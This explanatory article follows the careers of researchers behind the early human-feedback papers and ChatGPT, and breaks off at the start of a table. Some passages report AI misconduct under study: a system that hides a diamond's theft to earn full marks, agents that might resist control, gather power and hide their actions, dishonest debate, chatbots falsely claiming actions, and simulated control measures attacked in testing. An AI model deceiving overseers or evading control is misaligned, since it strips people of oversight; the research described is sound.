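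The safety argument for WebGPT was public long before ChatGPT existed. Ngo remembers Schulman, one of the four project leads, giving reasons to think of the project as alignment work, roughly that models able to look things up would be more honest. Documents from the time support this account. The paper's acknowledgements credit Christiano and Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, with suggesting the project, and Amodei with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy. OpenAI's post about WebGPT described more truthful AI as the aim. Hilton's *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* explains some of the motivation in detail. He wanted a practical project, achievable within a few years, that would resemble the later problem of aligning AGI in as many ways as possible. The written versions of the argument put more weight on helping people check answers than Ngo's summary does. These sources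 don't establish what each of the 18 authors privately wanted.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Schulman led its creation, according to his profile at Stanford HAI, an AI institute.

In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model to InstructGPT" and described the training. The team started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. The team combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. The remaining steps were the same as for InstructGPT, and the team repeated them several times.

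A fault from the summarisation work reappeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that the model was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough and partly because of over-optimisation, for which it cited Stiennon and colleagues.

Ngo gives a different account, calling WebGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. He understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. A researcher who had been on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback and dropped only the unreliable browsing.

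The launch post doesn't mention WebGPT, but the names in its acknowledgements give Ngo's account some support. They begin with Schulman and include 10 of WebGPT's 18 authors and 10 of InstructGPT's 20. Several people, such as Hilton and Ouyang, had worked on both. But the documented method and data came from InstructGPT, and WebGPT answered single questions instead of holding a conversation. Schulman and several of his collaborators clearly carried their experience from one project to the next, while the claim about the code rests on what Ngo heard.

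Ngo argues that RLHF was important to ChatGPT because, in a published comparison, labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to one more than 100 times its size. He mistakenly takes the larger model to be a version of GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning. It was plain GPT-3, so the result cannot show what reinforcement learning added.

### The safety argument for larger models

ChatGPT also needed a powerful language model underneath, and some of the human-feedback researchers had argued on safety grounds for building one. A model has to understand language fairly well before anyone can usefully correct what it says about right and wrong. Amodei told Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", according to her book *Empire of AI*, which Ngo quotes. He also told her that nobody knew what AGI would look like,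 so researchers should practise on systems that presented some of the same difficulties. In Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, also quoted by Ngo, Irving remembers struggling to get language models to obey instructions until the team decided to "just make the language models stronger".

The early experiments give this argument some support. Christiano's 2017 prototype had not been promising, and the GPT-2 summaries of 2019 were mostly copied sentences. But later results weaken it. The smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest GPT-2, and it followed instructions well enough that labellers preferred it to plain GPT-3. This is not a clean test, because it also had GPT-3's training methods and much better labels, but it suggests that researchers could have learned a good deal about human feedback at GPT-2's scale. The argument also has no obvious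 stopping point, since a larger model will always show difficulties that the current one does not.

Ngo reports that Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 AI chips. He understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, so safety research was probably not Amodei's only reason.

Christiano's position is in dispute. In a passage about GPT-2, Mallaby names him, Amodei and Irving as favouring aggressive scaling. Christiano told Ngo that he did not support it, and Ngo's understanding is that he opposed it inside the company. Ngo had not yet joined OpenAI at the time, and he could find no public criticism of the company by Christiano from those years. Christiano did want to use language models. By his own account, the fine-tuning team had to build a lot of infrastructure for scaling them while colleagues were developing GPT-2. He could have wanted this and still opposed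 a larger GPT-2, but the evidence that he opposed it is his own statement, made years later.

Irving took the case for language models to DeepMind, where Ngo then worked. According to Ngo, the few people there who thought seriously about AGI expected it to come from systems that learned by acting in virtual worlds, and the company took little notice of GPT-2. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, thought language was of limited value without experience of the real world. Irving replied that people have that experience and have already put it into words. Mallaby writes that Irving knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to do better.

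In 2020, Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Ngo considers Sparrow important for DeepMind's later Gemini models. He also recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer path to AGI than reinforcement learning, though Sparrow then combined the two. Hassabis had expected Sparrow to fail because using reinforcement learning this way "seemed too easy". He later concluded that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

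## Which authors went on to safety research, government and oversight?

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 to work for the British government. Christiano joined the American government a few months later, and in May 2024 Leike resigned from OpenAI and accused it of neglecting safety. Some younger people who had learned the work alongside them moved to safety organisations, and several campaigned for changes at OpenAI. Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026 as a director of the foundation that controls it, which dismayed some people who shared his worries about AI.

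### Irving in government and independent research

Irving joined the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), later renamed the AI Security Institute, as a research director and became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained that he thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Every technique he knew of still had to pass some important test before anyone could rely on it. He thought most people at AI companies meant well, but the market pushed them to put speed before caution, and governments could help them coordinate. Few senior researchers were doing technical work connected to policy. He asked many people whether he should move, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

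He also described the change as a personal relief after more than six years at OpenAI and DeepMind. Safety research inside an AI company makes AI safer but also speeds up AI progress. He believed the benefits outweighed the faster progress in many cases, yet he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

At first he worked mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. In his first few days, colleagues asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, promises AI companies made around an international summit in May 2024.

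In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving recalled that he gradually moved on from safety cases, until he spent about 80% of his time across most of AISI's research teams and the rest on alignment. He also explained that the institute's work depends on the type of risk. AISI's staff can try to break the safeguards that companies already have against people who want a chatbot's help with biological weapons. But when AISI started to study how to contain an AI system that might work against its developers, no company had such defences, so one team had to build simulated ones for another to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind.

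Irving had assumed that leaving DeepMind meant giving up technical safety research, because the projects he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computing power. By 2026 he was calling this "a bad take". Some experiments do need those resources, but he thought company teams had come to see those experiments as the important ones, partly through groupthink. Outside organisations could try other strategies.

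In the same post, he announced that he was leaving AISI for family reasons but would stay on as an adviser. He planned to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit. He still believed in government work and encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his job. His claim that AISI's research influences important policy decisions is hard to check, since he says much of this influence happens behind the scenes.

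The nonprofit, Resolution, follows from an old disagreement between Irving and Amodei. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the two had sketched it on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on a lot of good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected some kind of break in that pattern between human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because none of the training data would come from beyond human level.

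Irving had seen a small version of this problem at DeepMind. His team had trained Sparrow mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models may carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably, but does not think anyone should count on it. If Amodei is right, it makes sense to study safety on the most advanced models available. On Irving's view, problems that current models are too weak to show matter more.

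One such problem came out of the group's early work on debate. Irving had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI, and she ran experiments in which two people argued about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know the answer. The dishonest debater could win by giving a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater might suspect a mistake, but the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. Irving says there is still no good solution.

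Researchers can't test this properly with today's models, because the models' debates break down after a few exchanges. Resolution plans to study such obstacles with mathematical models and small experiments, then advise AI companies on which training methods avoid them. Irving does not think any one of its projects is especially likely to succeed.

### Leike's resignation from OpenAI

Leike has spent his career at AI companies. After a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory at the Australian National University, he worked at DeepMind and then took over alignment research at OpenAI when Christiano left. In July 2023 OpenAI put him and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a new Superalignment team. The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build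 an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and use it to help align stronger systems. This resembled the recursive plans of 2018, which had no deadline or budget.

Leike resigned less than a year later. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) that Leike publicly said the team had been short of resources. Leike also said that OpenAI had not kept its promise about computing power. He thought the company was increasingly hostile to its safety mission and was neglecting the safety of its next generation of models. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had much more to do on safety.

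Leike moved to Anthropic the same month. *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, describes him as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. His path only partly resembles Irving's and Christiano's, because Anthropic sells AI models and competes directly with OpenAI. He objected to how OpenAI treated safety and continued doing safety research at Anthropic.

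### The exit agreements and the younger researchers

That same week, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to her report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to say that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Within days OpenAI began telling former staff that it would not hold them to the agreement.

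Hilton then revealed that he had signed one when he left in 2023, and said he did so only to keep his equity. In June 2024 he and three others from the human-feedback projects, Saunders, Wainwright and Ziegler, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its thirteen signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to protect people who went public after other routes had failed.

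The four had taken different routes to that letter:

- **Jacob Hilton** went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit Christiano had founded, and from practical projects such as WebGPT to mathematical theory. In one project he looked for ways to estimate how often a language model would produce an output so rare that ordinary testing would never find it.
- **William Saunders** was an author of the WebGPT paper but of none of the four main papers. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on scalable oversight, including a 2022 project that trained models to point out flaws in summaries so that people could judge them better. He resigned in February 2024. That September he told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had for long periods had security weaknesses that would have let hundreds of employees steal its most advanced models.
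- **Carroll Wainwright**, a physicist and a co-founder of the forecasting site Metaculus, was one of the primary authors of the InstructGPT paper. He had left OpenAI by the time he signed the letter.
- **Daniel Ziegler** had left several years earlier for Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. He led a 2022 study there that tried to make a text filter so reliable that people who were deliberately looking for its mistakes would struggle to find any. He was later a co-author of the 2025 paper by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which measured AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

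Jeff Wu is harder to classify because he co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers, which advanced capabilities, as well as the human-feedback papers. He was first author of the paper on summarising books, later studied the internal workings of language models, and left OpenAI in 2024.

In April 2025, Wu, Hilton, Saunders, Wainwright and Ngo were among twelve former employees who asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The company was then planning a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. They argued that this control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people like them. The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. It is unclear how much the brief contributed, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware were also reviewing the plan. Christiano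 later joined the nonprofit's board.

### Christiano in theory and government

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 to work on a problem that human feedback does not solve. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. A person judges the system's work through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens, the person will still give the system full marks.

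The system's network may contain information showing that the diamond is gone. The researchers wanted to train the system to report this when asked. But if people reward the answers that look right to them, they may teach it to report what a person watching the camera would believe. Christiano had the same worry about the email assistant, which could influence the evidence its user relied on.

The center also had a team, led by Barnes, that tested whether AI models could do dangerous things, such as acquire resources and copy themselves without human help. In 2023 the team became a separate organisation called METR.

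In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and Christiano stayed on as a senior technical adviser. He worked on evaluating the most advanced models, including for abilities that could threaten national security, and on ways to reduce the risks.

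He wrote much less for the public while in government. Some longtime readers of his posts thought he had already given up speaking publicly in exchange for influence before he had any involvement with OpenAI's board.

### The seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. It owns about a quarter of the company but has special rights to appoint and replace all of the company's directors.

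Christiano attends the company's own board as an observer, without a vote. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation's announcement distinguishes his seat on its board from his observer role at the company. Nine people, including Altman, were full members of both boards at the time. Only Christiano and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, were members of just the Foundation's board.

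According to the announcement, Christiano was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, but in that role he would recuse himself from all model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI. Evaluating models had been a large part of his government work, so the government lost much of his help when he took the seat. It is unclear how long he held both positions. By mid-November, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center and described his government work as past.

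Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September 2026, that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He hoped to contribute expertise at a critical moment, and was encouraged that other directors and OpenAI's leaders took the issues seriously.

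Christiano thought the danger was close mainly because AI systems might soon be able to do all the work of AI research, and would then improve their successors, which could make further improvements even faster. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate its research fully within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, he thought, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade, and he believed the result would be superintelligence.

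Christiano's other reason was that companies train AI agents with reinforcement learning to get as much reward as possible. He thought this might lead agents to resist human control, gather power and hide what they had done, and he saw recent incidents as evidence that the risk was more than theoretical. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without better alignment methods, and thought most people could die. He put the overall risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that the figures were personal beliefs rather than results from a precise model.

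Christiano stressed that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI and its competitors by behaviour and results they could verify.

Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures and stop a model's release, even if the company's own risk rules would allow the release. But in Christiano's scenario, the danger comes from models doing research inside the company, which they could do before any release. The committee's power to require safety measures might cover this, though halting a release is the only measure the agreement specifies.

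Formal power can also fail when directors try to use it. In November 2023 an earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. A safety committee that stopped an important model could face similar pressure.

### Would the seat keep him quiet?

Some safety researchers thought the appointment would do more harm than good. One of them, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, resigned from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where Christiano's ideas were influential. This critic argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field over the previous decade, and that the field could not recover unless its members were willing to describe the companies' conduct honestly. The critic thought ties to OpenAI had already led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to act with less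 integrity, and that by joining the board Christiano was in effect agreeing not to speak plainly about the company.

In 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former employees who might still be bound by exit agreements not to criticise the company. Christiano, by then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, was on the list. He had never said publicly whether he had signed such an agreement. When people discussed his appointment online in September 2026, one cited this as a reason to doubt that he would speak out if OpenAI behaved badly.

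Christiano answered at length and confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement, but he disagreed with one questioner's account of what it meant in law and in practice. He said he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and still owned none. A participant who had counted his silence against him found the explanation reasonable.

He had no equity that OpenAI could take away to punish him while he worked for the government. But the public had good reason to want to know about the agreement much earlier, because he was a senior official at an institute that evaluated OpenAI's models and had once promised not to criticise the company. Hilton had disclosed his own agreement more than two years before.

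Others defended the decision to take the seat. Some argued that the field needs both independent critics and people inside powerful institutions, and that one person can't easily be both. Christiano had already given up most of his public role to work in government, so he had less to lose than someone who still spoke freely. One commenter considered technical work for OpenAI unethical, because the company would use it to increase capabilities, but thought a seat on the safety committee was defensible. The commenter trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if the committee turned out to be useless.

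Readers also disagreed about whether he was already holding back. Several thought he had said that he softened his writing because he was now a director, but one found the September statement stark compared with his earlier writing.

Two months later he was much blunter in the interview with Patel, published on 16 November. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless the industry slowed down. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he had changed his mind partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

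He also said AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms "right now", because their security was too weak to prevent theft. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival country could steal its methods and race ahead. He said unsophisticated intruders had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He estimated a fix would take at least several months, and perhaps a year. Saunders had described similar weaknesses to the Senate in 2024, but only after leaving OpenAI.

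The interview shows that a director can publicly call for OpenAI to stop some of its most important work, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument. It is weaker evidence that he would expose misconduct, because he was speaking as a private citizen and criticised two companies for a weakness they shared. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but did not say who opposed it.

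## Which authors went on to build commercial models and companies?

Schulman co-led the team that trained the models behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Amodei and Tom Brown founded Anthropic, where Amanda Askell works on the character of its model, Claude. Ryan Lowe led OpenAI's first effort to put human feedback into products, but now thinks preferences are a poor guide to what people value. Several of these people considered their commercial work to be alignment work, and they were right by the usual definition, which covers both a polite customer-service bot and a superintelligence that people can control.

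### What a post-training job involves

Schulman described his job to Patel in a 2024 interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, when he still led post-training at OpenAI. He explained that post-training takes a model that can imitate almost any web page and narrows it to one persona, a helpful assistant.

Much of the work consists of noticing a fault and collecting data to fix it. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, which they could not do. Schulman's team added roughly 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it lacked such an ability. These were enough to fix the problem, even mixed in with the other training data, and the model also became more honest about abilities the examples had not mentioned.

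The team also had to choose tasks that labellers could understand. Earlier instruction-following models were in effect asked to complete a piece of text in a helpful way, which Schulman thought confused both the labellers and the model. Most people already had an idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so conversations were easier to label, and the resulting model behaved more consistently. However, labellers usually judged one message at a time. A short reply that ends with a question may be the best move in a conversation, but on its own it looks less complete than a long reply covering every possibility. Schulman suggested this as one cause of chatbots' wordiness, and added that many people like bullet points and long answers.

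OpenAI hired different labellers for scientific questions and for English prose, and sometimes brought in experts. Schulman found some of them at least as good at the tasks as the researchers, and much more careful. Running this operation took the skills the group had learned between 2019 and 2022, applied on a larger scale.

Patel pointed out that the latest GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original. On the standard Elo scale, that means people would prefer the newer model in about 64% of comparisons. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, and said it came from many small improvements, such as better data, more of it, new kinds of human judgment, and more rounds of releasing a model and learning from its use.

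He thought this made post-training "something of a moat", an advantage that competitors find hard to copy. A company needs many skilled people, and much of what they know is not written down. He said good researchers in this area understand everything from the reinforcement learning algorithm to the instructions for labellers. But a smaller company can close much of the gap by training on a stronger model's answers or using that model as a judge.

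Post-training also involves deciding what the model should do when people want different things from it. Schulman's team was about to publish the Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave. He named four parties whose wishes might conflict: the user, the developer who builds an app on the model, OpenAI, and the rest of humanity. As a rough rule, he wanted models to follow instructions unless doing so would harm other people. The team worked through difficult cases in the document because he did not want it to be a list of nice-sounding principles.

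OpenAI classed all this as alignment. *Our approach to alignment research* described RLHF as the company's main technique for aligning its deployed models. It also listed two other approaches, training AI to help people evaluate other AI and training AI to do alignment research. Someone on the post-training team could honestly say they worked on alignment while doing almost nothing on either of those two.

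Schulman told Patel that RLHF "does feel very safe", because a model trained this way is only trying to write a message that people will approve of. He was less confident about models that carry out long tasks with tools, and he expected higher-stakes uses to require a different approach. Companies have since started training models for such tasks, so his reassurance now applies to less of their work.

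Schulman said that if AGI arrived much sooner than expected, OpenAI might need to slow down, and the companies would have to agree on limits. When Patel asked what they would be waiting for during a pause, Schulman said he didn't have a good answer.

### Schulman at three companies

Schulman studied physics, briefly tried neuroscience, and then earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, where he worked on robotics and reinforcement learning, according to Stanford HAI. He came to language models later than Christiano or Irving. GPT-2 did not fully convince him, and he changed his team's direction only after GPT-3, to see what they could do with language models. Enthusiasm for the technology was therefore part of his motive, alongside the arguments for honest models that Ngo remembers. His account also supports Ngo's view that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, since he recalled deciding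 after the first version of WebGPT that the next should hold a conversation.

Schulman was already leading alignment for products such as ChatGPT when Leike resigned in May 2024 and the Superalignment team broke up. Futurism reported that Schulman then took over OpenAI's lead safety position. Three months later he left for Anthropic.

The forum post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* reproduces Schulman's note to colleagues, in which he wrote that he wanted to focus more on alignment, return to hands-on technical work, and do research with people deeply engaged in the topics that interested him most. He said that lack of support was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research.

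This is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint that OpenAI had denied his team enough computing power. Leike was in a better position to know what Superalignment had received. Schulman had been aligning products that OpenAI needed to sell, and that work may have gotten resources more easily. People are also unlikely to criticize their employer in a farewell note to colleagues. Still, Schulman had led the company's safety work for several months by then, and he volunteered the praise.

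At Anthropic, Schulman worked on scalable oversight, the problem the human-feedback group had set out to solve, and on improving written descriptions of how models should behave. He stayed only about five months. In February 2025, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* that he was moving to a new company led by Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Goldman could not establish why he had left Anthropic so soon. Schulman said in a statement that he had enjoyed the research environment but had found another opportunity "extremely compelling". He thanked Leike and Amodei, among others, and did not mention alignment.

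Murati's company became Thinking Machines Lab. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel introduced Schulman as its chief scientist. Schulman had told Patel two years earlier that post-training depended on knowledge held inside a few companies. The lab's first product, Tinker, makes part of post-training available to outsiders through a service that makes it easier for researchers and developers to fine-tune open models.

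In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released its first large model, which has 975 billion parameters, and published all of them so that anyone could adapt it. The announcement, *Inkling* (2026), gives the company's mission as building AI "that extends human will and judgment". Schulman had used similar words in 2024, when he told Patel that he mostly wanted models to be an extension of people's will. This is a recognisable idea of alignment, and it gives customers a great deal of control, including the freedom to train away any restraint the developers put in.

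Thinking Machines has had trouble keeping people with these skills. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that two of its co-founders and another founding researcher went back to OpenAI in January 2026. One of the three, Barret Zoph, had helped Schulman build OpenAI's post-training team. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason for the departures, though the lack of a clear product plan had also frustrated some staff.

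### Amodei, Brown and Askell at Anthropic

Amodei and Brown left OpenAI at the end of 2020, when a group of staff disagreed with its leaders about safety and other priorities. In 2021 they founded Anthropic with several of these colleagues. They planned to study safety on their own advanced models and to fund the research partly by selling access to those models.

None of the seven people on OpenAI's Reflection team had joined Anthropic by 2022, although Amodei had helped direct that team's research. Anthropic still had plenty of relevant experience, because Amodei had worked on the first three of the four main papers, Brown on the first two, and Askell on the InstructGPT paper. By April 2022, all three had helped Anthropic train its own assistant with human feedback.

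Amodei had moved into management well before this, first leading a safety team at OpenAI and then becoming its vice-president of research. As Anthropic's chief executive he raises money, negotiates with governments and decides what the company will build, so he uses his knowledge of human feedback mostly to direct other people's research.

Amodei presents the whole of Anthropic as a safety project. He argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders, where they can study the best models and influence how other developers behave. On this view, revenue serves safety because it keeps the company among the leaders. Almost any commercial job at Anthropic then counts as a contribution to safety, so his description is a poor test of whether a particular job reduces risk. Knowing what the company gives up when safety and sales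 conflict would be more informative.

Brown helped with the first human-feedback experiments, but his main contribution to the field has been large-scale engineering. He was first author of the GPT-3 paper and led the engineering of that model, and at Anthropic he has worked on the computing infrastructure needed to train and run Claude.

Askell's job is much harder to assign to either side. She is a philosopher by training and worked on OpenAI's policy team before moving to Anthropic, where she leads the work on Claude's character. She and her colleagues decide which traits Claude should have, such as curiosity, honesty and a willingness to disagree with the user, then train the model to show them.

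Anthropic explained the training method in 2024. Claude writes messages relevant to a particular trait, then writes several replies to each and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Training then works much as in RLHF, but with Claude's rankings instead of people's. People choose and adjust the traits, and check how each one affects the model's behaviour. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution, with Askell as its main author, describing the values and conduct it wants from Claude.

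A likeable character helps to sell a chatbot. Anthropic argues that developing one is also alignment work, because developers cannot write a rule for every situation and the model's general dispositions will govern what it does in situations nobody foresaw. This argument depends on whether good behaviour lasts as models become more capable, the subject of an old disagreement between Amodei and Irving. Askell may be doing some of the most important safety work in the industry if Amodei is right, but if Irving is right, her work will have made today's products better and safer without solving the problem that worried the original group.

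### Lowe's turn against preferences

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Lowe and Long Ouyang talked about their work in *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a discussion with the software company Arize. Lowe recalled that Christiano, who then managed the alignment team, had written the proposal for what became InstructGPT. So the move from research to product began with Christiano, whose worries about losing control of AI had shaped the research plan.

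Ouyang said the team aimed for alignment, and that better models were sometimes a side effect. Lowe called the product group the short-term alignment team, which matches Hilton's term, practical alignment.

Part of Lowe's skill was knowing which kind of human data to collect. He explained that if a model writes terrible summaries, it learns little from people ranking them, so it is better to start with good examples for it to imitate. Rankings become useful later, for finer adjustments. He said that when to switch was still an open question.

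He also had doubts about the training target, because training on rankings rewards outputs that "sound good to humans", and he thought more powerful models might find deceptive ways to score well. He was uneasy about aligning models to the average labeller and did not want OpenAI to become a moral dictator.

Lowe had left OpenAI by May 2024. In a comment on the funding site Manifund, he wrote that he had spent many months looking for people working on how to align AI with human values, and that a small team at the Meaning Alignment Institute was top of his list. He was commenting on Klingefjord's *Wise AI*, a grant proposal to train an open model on data about what people value. He gave $5,000 of the $5,550 it raised there and agreed to advise the project. In March 2024 the institute had released a paper on human values that Lowe co-wrote and OpenAI funded, so his new direction began with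 the company's support.

He is now a main contributor to the full-stack alignment research programme, which the Meaning Alignment Institute launched in July 2025. In the workshop version of its founding paper, Lowe, Edelman and colleagues argued that even an AI system that does exactly what its user intends will lead to dangerous outcomes if it operates inside institutions with bad aims. The institute's announcement, *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, illustrates this with social media. A person wants friendship, but the recommendation system records clicks and the company counts daily active users, so nobody is measuring friendship.

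The longer version of the paper applies a similar criticism to RLHF. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference shows what someone chose but not why. Someone may put their career before their family out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ranking looks the same either way. Rankings also make moral arguments look like differences of taste. One group may put free speech above content moderation because free speech helps people find the truth, and another may put moderation first to protect people's dignity. The groups could debate those reasons, but a list of preferences leaves them out.

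Edelman and colleagues don't think written principles solve the problem either. They name OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitutional method as examples of values written as plain text, with no theory of what a value is or how one supports another. They expect developers to keep patching such documents as vague principles fail in new situations. As a co-author, Lowe thus criticizes the approach that Schulman and Askell took up after the early human-feedback work.

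Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record how a person's values fit together and distinguish those values from passing wants, addictions and slogans. An assistant asked about health might learn that the user cares about the vitality and joy of exercise, and stop treating a longer life as the only goal. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

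Its treatment of RLHF seems partly unfair. It groups the method with recommendation systems that maximise engagement, whereas the InstructGPT labellers compared answers carefully, following written instructions about truth and harm. Its objection that comparisons leave out the labellers' reasons is stronger. When labellers disagreed about the two wedding-dress summaries, the reward model learned from their choices but had no direct record of what was wrong with either summary.

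### Ouyang, Radford and the product staff

Ouyang worked on both the summarization paper and InstructGPT, and OpenAI named him in the acknowledgements for ChatGPT. He described this work as alignment, but expected it to stop working on tasks that people can't easily judge. He told Arize that a contractor can compare two stories about frogs, but might need a very long time to judge an AI's code review, or might be unable to judge it at all. He saw scalable oversight as the answer, and was also interested in checking the steps a model takes, since a person may be able to judge part of a task but not the whole.

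Alec Radford worked mainly on language models rather than safety, so his career is not an example of someone leaving safety for commerce. He was first author of the GPT-2 paper and did more than almost anyone to show what language models could do. He built the 2017 prototype with Christiano and co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers, contributing his knowledge of the underlying models. He left OpenAI at the end of 2024 to do independent research and later became an adviser to Thinking Machines.

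Peter Welinder and Fraser Kelton were already responsible for products at OpenAI when they and 18 others wrote the Ouyang and colleagues paper, so they did not have to give up careers in safety to work in business. Welinder had started at OpenAI in robotics research and became vice-president of product. Kelton was head of product, and left in 2023 for the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Their job was to find out what customers needed and turn research models into a service that people would pay for. The human-feedback project needed this work because its training data came largely from customers' requests.

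## What does a count of all the authors show?

The authors whose careers are easiest to follow are mostly the famous ones, so they are a poor guide to the whole group. The four main papers name 29 different people: six in 2017, then five new names in 2019, three in 2020 and fifteen in 2022. Judging by their latest confirmed roles, 11 went into safety research or oversight, and another 11 train or sell commercial AI or lead companies that do. Three do something else, and the public record is too thin to place the other four. Several of these jobs could reasonably go in a different category, which could break the tie between the two largest groups.

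The count goes by what a person's latest confirmed job is mainly for, whatever their reasons for taking it:

- **Safety research or oversight** means studying how to keep AI under control, or assessing the risks of AI systems.
- **Commercial training or product** means building, training or selling a company's models, which includes training them to behave well.
- **Company leadership** means founding or running an AI company, or directing its research as chief scientist.
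- **Other** covers any known job outside those three categories.

In the table, "next main role" means the role that followed the person's work on these papers. A year in brackets is the year of the latest evidence for an older role.

| Author | First paper | Next main role | Latest confirmed role | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2017 | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Head of the center; director, OpenAI Foundation | Safety |
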